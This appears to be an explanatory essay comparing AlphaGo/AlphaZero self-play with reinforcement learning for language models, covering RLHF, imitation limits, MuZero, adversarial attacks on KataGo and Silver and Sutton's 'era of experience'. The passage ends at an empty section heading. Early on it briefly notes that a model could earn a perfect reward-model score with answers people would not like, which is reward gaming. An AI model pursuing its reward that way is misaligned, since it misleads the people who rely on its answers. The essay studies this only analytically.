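# The self-play analogy from AlphaGo to language models

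## Learning by imitation and learning by trial and error

The self-play analogy compares language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with programs that play board games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo had first studied games between people and then practised against itself. Its 2017 successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games and became stronger still. Language models also start by studying human work, in their case text, and their developers now add practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The analogy is that practice will take language models past human ability, as it did AlphaGo. How plausible that is depends on what each kind of learning needs and what limits it.

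### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of human writing. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token the human writer used a little more probable. This procedure reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is zero if the network was certain of it, and about ten bits if the network gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance. To produce text, the program draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

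A model fresh from pretraining predicts web text, which doesn't necessarily make it useful. It may continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3, its large model at the time. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is still imitation, but of a smaller and better chosen set of texts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward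 model scored the answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

That last step is already reinforcement learning (RL), learning by trial and error from a reward. In a sense, then, language models have been learning by trial and error for years. But while AlphaGo's reward came from the rules of Go, this reward is a prediction of what a few dozen people would like, and a model could earn a perfect score with answers those people would not like.

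### A student of chess

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe RL as learning which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible, when nobody names the right action and the learner has to find it by trying. A student who wants to learn chess can go through a book of master games, covering each move and guessing it before she looks. That is imitation, and pretraining works in much the same way. She can also play games herself and learn by trial and error, as in RL.

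The student's *policy* is whatever in her picks the next move. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it formally as a function π(s, a), the probability that the learner takes action *a* in state *s*. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a pretrained network already is a policy before any RL. Imitation and trial and error both change the student's policy, but they differ in what drives the change.

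When a chess student learns by playing, *reward* drives her learning. Reward is a number that the learning is supposed to increase, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In chess it arrives only at the end, so until then she has to rely on a *value function*, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position. Reward and value can differ for a while. A student who has just given up her queen has not yet received any reward, but her position may have a very high value if checkmate follows in three moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that AlphaGo used policy networks to select moves and separate value networks to evaluate positions.

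The *environment* is everything the student acts on and gets a response from, here the board, the rules and the opponent. A language model's environment may be a computer on which it runs code, or a program that checks proofs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. For the student, that is a single game from the first move to the last. For a language model, it is a whole attempt at a task, which can run past 100,000 tokens. A *verifier* is any procedure that checks an outcome. The rules of chess are a perfect verifier of checkmate. An answer key at the back of a puzzle book is a good one, though it may contain misprints. Her coach is also a verifier when she asks him whether a plan was sound, but he can be wrong. Verifiers for language models vary in reliability too, from proof checkers and unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should) to a second language model's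 assessment.

### How far copying can go

It seems obvious that a copy cannot be better than the original. This is nearly true, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out where it fails. Suppose that *k* players contribute equally to the data and a model learns to imitate them perfectly. In position *x* it will then play move *y* with the average of their probabilities:

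f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

In their simplified setting, which scores moves one position at a time, expected reward is a linear function of these probabilities. The copy's reward is therefore the average of its teachers' rewards, so it cannot exceed the best teacher's.

The exception comes from how the model picks its moves. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most likely option. Near zero, the model plays its most likely move nearly every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. If weak players make different mistakes, the sensible move gets more votes than any single mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this with small networks that learned chess purely by predicting the text of online games, drawn from a database of about a billion. They removed all games by players above a cut-off rating. With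 cut-offs of 1000 and 1300, the networks played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. They also found that low temperature helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages.

The third network, with a rating cut-off of 1500, did not outplay the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Their measurements fit this explanation, since moves in common positions varied less at higher cut-offs, leaving less for a vote to average out. They add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A model that learns by copying can thus become somewhat better than its best single teacher, but it still relies on what its teachers knew.

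Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compare imitation and self-play more directly in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper. They warn that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. They trained one network to predict expert moves and another with the same architecture through self-play, in which the program plays against itself. The first remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the second beat it at Go within 24 hours of training.

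However good the teachers are, copying also requires that somebody has already done the thing. Sutton and Barto point out that it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of all the situations a learner will meet. Our student's own mistakes soon put her in positions that no master ever reached, and the book of master games doesn't show her how to get out of them. DeepMind (2017) gave a similar reason for building AlphaGo Zero, that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

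### When trial and error can start

Learning by trial and error requires a signal of success and a learner who sometimes succeeds, but no examples of good play. If the student plays a grandmaster every evening from her first day, she will lose every game, and because the results are all the same, she can learn almost nothing from them about which of her moves were better than others.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo on rented computers, contains a neat way of putting numbers on this. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asks how much a model can learn from one attempt if it currently has probability *p* of giving the right answer. A model that sees the right answer, as in pretraining, receives −log₂ p bits of information. A model that tries an answer and hears only "right" or "wrong" receives on average

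−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is never more than one. Patel's example is an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that has to complete "The sky is". At *p* = 1/100,000, the formulas give about 16.6 bits for seeing the word "blue" and about 0.0002 bits for a blind guess. At *p* = 1/2 the two methods tie at one bit. Jang adds the extreme case: a policy with no chance at all of producing the right answer never gets a signal. The calculation covers only the quantity of information, and leaves out whether the lesson is worth having. A token copied from a mediocre writer delivers its bits just as well as one from an expert.

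Language models have good reason to imitate first, because a network that emits random tokens will not produce a working program or a valid proof in any practical amount of time. Pretraining raises the success rate from almost zero to a level where RL can take over. AlphaGo Zero could skip imitation because its opponent also began with random moves, and a game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play. Jang also credits its tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. The search keeps finding moves somewhat better than the network's own, so the network always has something to learn from.

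Even a learner who sometimes succeeds has to work out which actions helped. If the student wins after 50 moves, she can't tell from the win alone which moves were good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Patel describes the common method for language models as reinforcing the rollouts that pass a test, which strengthens every token in them, including those that contributed nothing. The problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. An accurate value function makes it easier, because the student can see at which move her chances improved.

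Learning by trial and error also involves a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation, which pure imitation avoids. To win today, the student should play the opening that has worked best for her, but she can only find out whether a better one exists by trying openings that may lose. Sutton and Barto note that a learner who only explores or only exploits will fail at the task.

### The analogy and its four pieces

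Hassabis (2026), who heads Google DeepMind, explains in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, which reinforced the strongest winning strategies. He adds that the company's latest Gemini models use some of the same techniques. In *The Paradigm*, a post on a machine-learning blog, jbetker (2025) says that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were trained by the same method, large-scale learning from data followed by RL towards a specific goal. The source of the reward has changed since the first ChatGPT. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RL with verifiable rewards, meaning practice on tasks such as mathematics and code puzzles that a program can mark, became a major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). On this view, language models are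 now at about the stage where AlphaGo moved from human games to self-play. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that same year that an "era of experience" is beginning.

The analogy draws on programs that learned in different ways, though. Language models resemble AlphaGo, which began by imitating human players, but the most striking evidence that a learner can succeed without human examples comes from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which never imitated anyone.

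Forecasts of when AI could transform the economy depend partly on whether language models can learn from practice instead of human examples. If they can only recombine and tidy up what people have written, their skill should level off not far above that of good human experts, and further progress would require new human work. If practice can replace human examples, progress would be limited by computing power and the supply of tasks with a usable signal of success, both of which might grow much faster than the stock of expert writing.

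AlphaGo Zero's training loop has an *improvement step* that turns the current policy into a slightly better one. The step used tree search to find stronger moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training made the network more likely to choose them. To improve in the same way, language models need either a version of search that works on open-ended text or another way to get better answers than they would ordinarily give.

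Go also has a clear *win signal*, because its rules determine exactly who has won with no extra work, whereas an essay or a business plan has no final score. The *supply of opponents or problems* was automatic in Go, since the program's opponent was always as strong as the program. A language model that has solved every problem in its training set needs a source of harder ones. The *environment* in Go was a simulated board, so fast that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. Code also runs quickly, but a clinical trial takes years, however capable the model that proposed it.

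## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero surpassed human play

Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs, each relying less on human input than the last. AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, AlphaZero dropped most of the Go-specific design, and MuZero could look ahead without being given the rules. All of them combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead that concentrates on the moves that seem best so far.

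### AlphaGo

The first AlphaGo had two networks. Its policy network learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through RL by playing against itself. Its value network learned to predict who would win those self-play games. During a match, the search used the policy network to narrow down the moves to consider. It judged the positions it reached by combining the value network's estimate with the results of quick simulated games, which a simpler, faster policy played to the end. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A larger version, which Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

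People remember the Seoul match mostly for Move 37 of the second game. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo is unlikely to have learned the move by copying experts, since experts thought it was wrong, so Move 37 became the standard example of a program going beyond the human play it learned from. It is still a single move, and Hassabis doesn't count it as full creativity, which he writes would require a system to invent a game as deep as Go.

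### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. It did without the quick simulated games and the hand-designed descriptions of the board that AlphaGo had used, and took only the positions of the black and white stones as input. A single network replaced the previous two. For a position *s* it outputs a probability *p* for every move and a value *v*, its estimate of how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training then repeats four steps:

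1. From the current position, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It plays a move according to the search's result, and searches again from the next position, now for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its values closer to the actual results. New games then use the adjusted network.

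Each simulation in step 1 begins at the current position and follows one line of play through the tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after move *a*. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves *b* available in the position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The formula adds an exploration bonus to the value estimate. The bonus is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the move's visits accumulate.

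When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position to the tree and updates the averages of all the moves that led there. If the game is over, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead of the network's evaluation. After the last simulation, the search converts its visit counts into move probabilities π, in proportion to N(s, a)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature like the one for language models. At τ = 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits.

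Step 4 minimises the loss

ℓ = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's value *v* with the actual result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The middle term is the same cross-entropy loss as in the pretraining of language models, and it is small when the network's probabilities *p* match the search's probabilities π. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search instead of a person. The last term multiplies ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of the network's parameters θ, by a small constant λ. It penalises large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising individual games.

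### Why the search can teach the network

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search makes 100 visits, split 20, 75 and 5. At τ = 1, the training target is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The middle term of the loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.12 for the priors and would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the target exactly.

With *c* set to 1, the exploration bonus at the end of the search is about 0.29 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.17 for C. The search kept visiting B even though it had the smallest bonus, so B's average value must have been roughly 0.25 higher than A's. The network initially rated A higher, but its evaluations of positions a few moves later favoured B. After training, it will suggest B immediately in similar positions, and the next search can use its visits to explore the moves after B.

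Search improves on the network's first guess because a position is often easier to judge once some of the moves have been played out. The first guess is based only on the current position, while the search combines evaluations of many later positions. Near the end of a game, some of these are finished games with a certain result. Silver and colleagues measured the difference after 40 days of training in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, and with search it reached 5,185, so it still had a much stronger player to imitate when training stopped. AlphaGo Lee, with its own search, was rated 3,739.

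But if the network misjudges a whole class of positions, a search that relies on it will usually misjudge them too. Training on the result *z* eventually corrects such errors, but only if self-play reaches those positions and one of the players exploits the mistake. To make its games more varied, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search. In the first 30 moves of a game, it also chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count, instead of always playing the most visited one.

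### Human games compared with self-play

The imitation network that Silver and colleagues compared with AlphaGo Zero had learned from games on KGS, an online Go server where mostly amateurs play. After three days of training, it predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-play network, which was nonetheless the much stronger player. Agreement with professionals is thus a poor measure of strength at this level. (On which network better predicted the *winners* of professional games, the paper contradicts itself: the text names the imitation network, but a table in the appendix gives the self-play network the smaller error.)

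AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat that exact version 100 games to 0 under the time limits used in the Seoul match. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The imitation network had learned mostly from amateurs, so AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human games are a useful starting point. Master shared AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and architecture but learned from human games first. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, then beat Master 89–11. Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed features and quick simulated games, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, but it shows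 that a program could surpass Master without human data.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order from human players. After three hours of training, it greedily focused on capturing stones, as a beginner does. Later it found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it came to prefer some previously unknown variations. Ladders, a simple type of capture that can run across the whole board, are one of the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

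### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge about Go beyond its rules. For example, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position, so each position from self-play could serve as eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using these symmetries and allowed for draws. They used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

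For each game, 5,000 TPUs generated self-play games while 64 newer ones trained the network. The opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, both champions among computer programs. The figures come from the 2017 preprint:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |
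| Opponent in 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) |
| Wins / draws / losses | 28 / 72 / 0 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 60 / 0 / 40 |

AlphaZero's often-quoted four hours of chess training was short more because it used many chips than because it needed little practice. Its nine hours of chess self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs and would have taken about five years on one, and the Go run would have taken about nineteen. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

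During a match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which values a move by the position it leads to if both sides play their best moves, so one badly misjudged position can distort the result. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the evaluations of many positions. Silver and colleagues suggest that this lets many of the neural network's errors cancel out.

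AlphaZero used the same general algorithm to learn chess and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play each time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the subject, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The two networks also had different inputs and outputs. The chess network chose among 4,672 encoded moves on an 8 × 8 board, while the Go network had 362 options, one for each point of a 19 × 19 board and one for passing.

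### MuZero: looking ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on a perfect simulator. For each move it considered, the rules gave the resulting position, the legal replies and, if the game was over, the outcome. Few real problems have such a simulator, so *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a neural network that learns to predict what matters for planning.

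MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into an internal state, a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible move and outputs the next internal state and the immediate reward. The third outputs move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search moves from one internal state to the next without using the game itself. Training compares the network's predictions over five steps with what the search recommended and what happened in play. The internal states don't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions made from them are accurate.

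MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. The claim that it learned "without any knowledge of the game rules" applies mainly to its lookahead. During training it still played millions of real games, in which the rules determined what each move did and who won, and it still received a list of the legal moves in the current position.

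MuZero's learned model was also more useful in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time rose to about a hundred times what it had in training. In the Atari games, the gains from search were smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate for those games. MuZero also still needed a great deal of experience. Even a version designed to learn from less play used 200 million frames per Atari game, about 39 days of non-stop play.

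### What the games supplied for free

These programs needed no human examples, but they benefited from several properties of board games that cost nothing and that other tasks may lack.

Exact rules are one requirement for this kind of search. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 200-move game takes 320,000 simulations, and each has to compute correctly what a series of moves would lead to. The rules of formal mathematics are just as exact, and Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a later theorem-proving system, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

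Go also allows unlimited resets. Losing a game does no lasting harm, and the program can start another at once. During its search, it can also try a move, evaluate what follows and take the move back. In a laboratory or a business, some actions can't be undone, and repeating the others takes time and money.

A player also can't change the result of a game by persuading a judge. But DeepMind still had to choose how to score games. The rules people use don't give a well-defined score if play stops before the borders between territories are settled, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final board.

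Self-play also supplied an opponent of equal strength throughout training. Each side therefore won roughly half the time, which is when a win-or-loss signal is most informative. The difficulty rose as the player improved, from the first random game to superhuman level, so nobody had to prepare harder exercises.

Go, chess and shogi are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see the whole board. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to such games, and MuZero doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

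### Blind spots in KataGo

In self-play, the opponent always matches the program's strength, but it also misjudges the same positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how serious this problem is in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. David Wu had trained KataGo with a method similar to AlphaZero's. The researchers trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could specialise in exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

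The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. This attack arguably exploited a quirk of the scoring rules, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. When the researchers repeated the training against this protected KataGo, they found a more basic weakness in its play. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was often above 99% until one move before the capture.

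Wang and colleagues' cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search. It still won 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo without the restriction on passing lost 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

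The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

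In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions in the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack. It won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. A new cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations. The researchers then ran a nine-round arms race, training an adversary and a defence in turn. A fresh adversary still won 81% of games against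 the final defender at 512 simulations, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. But it won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the arms race had made at least this attack much harder. The best adversary from the arms race still won 42% at 65,536 simulations.

Wu had suggested that KataGo might misjudge large rings because its network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network without this restriction, until it played at the level of top professionals. It lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary, so convolution is probably not the cause. They consider self-play a likely cause, though they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, a player will rarely lose a self-play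 game by building one, and the value network will get few training examples in which rings are dangerous.

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training evidently fell short of that, although its average play was far above human level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft program AlphaStar, may produce more robust players, although it would take more computing power.

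## The argument from AlphaZero to language models

In April 2025, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the best-known case for applying the lesson of the game programs to AI in general. The paper divides the field's recent history into periods. In the "era of simulation", RL programs mastered games and other tasks that came with a simulator and a clear reward, but never open-ended problems. In the "era of human data", large language models gained breadth but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. The paper predicts that in the coming "era of experience", agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) will have both, and will learn mostly from data they generate by interacting with their environment.

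### The ceiling in human data and human judgement

Silver and Sutton expect human data to run out as a source of progress. Developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model. New theorems, technologies and scientific results aren't in the data because nobody has found them yet. Silver and Sutton write that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurements. A program can generate synthetic data for a model to train on, but if the method of generating it stays the same, the model soon outgrows the data as it gets stronger. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because its opponent improved whenever it did.

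A model that generates its own attempts is still limited by human judgement if people score them. A rater can reward only what she recognises as good. She usually judges an answer by reading it, before anyone has tried it out, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If professional commentators had scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they would have marked down Move 37, and training on their scores would have made such moves rarer. AlphaGo's RL rewarded won games, so the commentators' opinions didn't affect its training.

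### The four changes

The agents that Silver and Sutton predict differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways. First, they would have long streams of experience. A chatbot typically carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next, and it aims only to give a good answer now. A health assistant with such a stream could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adapt its advice to what had worked. To reach a distant goal, it could also take steps that bring no benefit, or even a loss, in the short term.

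Their actions and observations would go beyond conversation. Agents were already starting to run code and operate a computer through its ordinary screen and mouse. Silver and Sutton add scientific instruments, such as a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The third change concerns reward. A grounded reward comes from an action's effects in the world. For an assistant that teaches Spanish, it might be the student's exam results, and for one that designs materials, it might be the measured strength of a material. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting a result, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it, rather than predicting from the recipe that it will be good.

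Somebody still has to choose which of these signals to reward. Silver and Sutton, who had argued with two colleagues in 2021 that maximising a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, accept that a general assistant needs goals that its user can change. They sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network, and that combines signals from the environment according to what the user wants. Training then has two levels. If φ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, the inner level looks for the policy that collects the most reward,

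π_φ = argmax_π E[ Σ_t r_φ(e_t, u_t) ]

where e_t stands for the signals from the environment at time *t* and u_t for the interaction with the user. The outer level adjusts φ so that the user is as satisfied as possible with π_φ. A request to get fitter might thus become a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's complaints would correct the mixture. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could in this way steer a great deal of independent learning.

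AlphaZero had no learned reward function like φ, because the rules of the game fixed the reward. A system with a learned reward has to infer what counts as success from a person's reactions, which brings back some of the human judgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove. Judging results is better than judging proposals, but a person's reaction is still much less exact than the score of a Go game. Silver and Sutton concede that such a reward is not guaranteed to perfectly match what people want.

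Finally, the agents would plan and reason about experience, and not only in human terms. Language models "think" by writing out intermediate steps in words, which they learned to do from human text. Silver and Sutton consider it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for this, and they expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find more efficient ones. They also propose that agents plan using a learned world model, which predicts an action's consequences and reward. MuZero planned this way in games, and a health assistant would use a world model to predict how recommending a gym might change a person's heart rate.

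### The argument step by step

Together with the wider analogy, this amounts to the following argument:

1. A system that learns only by imitating people cannot become much better than they are.
2. In Go, chess and shogi, self-play produced programs much better than any person.
3. Language models now have the ingredients for the same kind of learning: enough skill to succeed sometimes, a way to improve on their own answers, and environments to practise in.
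4. Enough important tasks supply a usable reward.
5. Therefore, practice will make language models superhuman, and soon.

The conclusion combines claims of very different strength. The most modest is that language models will become superhuman at tasks that a program can check, such as formal proofs and many programming problems. This could be true even if most other work never yields a usable reward. A stronger claim is that they will become superhuman broadly, including in medicine, management and law. That requires either a usable reward for most kinds of work or skills that transfer from checkable tasks to the rest. Expecting this within a few years also requires knowing how much practice the models need and how long each attempt takes, neither of which can be determined from the board game results.

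AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. If each attempt at a task took an hour, that many attempts would take about 5,000 years in sequence, but only six months for 10,000 copies working in parallel. Parallel copies help much less when each attempt is a two-year drug trial and the next trial depends on the results of the last. Ten rounds of learning would then take twenty years, however many trials ran at once. A language model starts with far more knowledge than AlphaZero did and may need much less practice, but nobody can infer from chess how much less. Silver and Sutton themselves say that waiting for real-world results may be a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

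Their conclusion falls between the modest claim and the broad one. They expect experience to give agents abilities beyond those of any human "in many domains". They say the transition to the new era is imminent but give no date by which agents will be superhuman.

The evidence from games is strong but limited. Besides the board games, Silver and Sutton list poker and Stratego, in which players hide information from each other, and video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, so RL has succeeded well beyond games like Go. But all these games had a simulator and a clear reward, which is why the argument needs its third and fourth steps. KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack also show that a program can be superhuman on average and still have serious blind spots.

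The claim about imitation is meant to show that practice is necessary for language models to surpass people, while the other premises are meant to show that practice is enough. If the claim about imitation were false, language models might surpass people without any practice, and the conclusion would still stand.

### Does imitation have a ceiling?

The chess experiments by Zhang and colleagues contradict the strictest version of the first premise. Two networks played above the rating of anyone they had copied, because favoring the most likely moves works like a vote among the players and filters out individual mistakes. Suppose that 40% of the players in the data find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes. A network that copies them perfectly and picks moves at random in these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. If it always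 plays the most likely move, it plays the best one every time. But if only 5% of the players find the best move and 60% fall into the same trap, a network that always plays the most likely move always falls into the trap, and does worse than one that picks at random. If no player would ever consider the best move, a perfect copy won't find it under either method.

Voting therefore makes a model more reliable at what many people can already do, but it doesn't explain how a model would find something that nobody knows. A language model can also have a broader range of skills than any of the people it learned from. Few people can write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose illnesses, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single language model does all three. They describe the level it reaches by imitation as "competent".

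In one passage they go further, writing that agents trained with human data and human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This doesn't follow from a limit on imitation. Mathematicians regularly go beyond existing knowledge, so a perfect copy of a working mathematician would also prove new theorems, and a thousand fast copies might prove many. The practical difficulty is that published mathematics consists mostly of finished results, with much less of the guessing and failed attempts that led to them, so a model has less opportunity to copy how mathematicians work than what they concluded.

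Silver and Sutton reply that a copy also inherits its teachers' mistaken ways of thinking. An AI system trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. A system without such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe. The reply is convincing for physics or medicine but less so for mathematics, where one can often make progress without observing anything, although the reasoning still needs some check.

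Even in the experimental sciences, a language model can learn from an experiment without RL in the usual sense. If it reads the result and changes its approach, it has used experience, although its parameters have not changed. Silver and Sutton count this as RL. In a footnote, they define an RL algorithm as one that adapts by trial and error "by any means", including adaptation within the model's current text. This broad definition makes it easier to defend the claim that experience is necessary, but it also weakens the link with AlphaZero, which improved because training changed its network.

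The first premise is most defensible in the cautious form Silver and Sutton give it at the start of their essay, where they say imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

### Disagreement over language models

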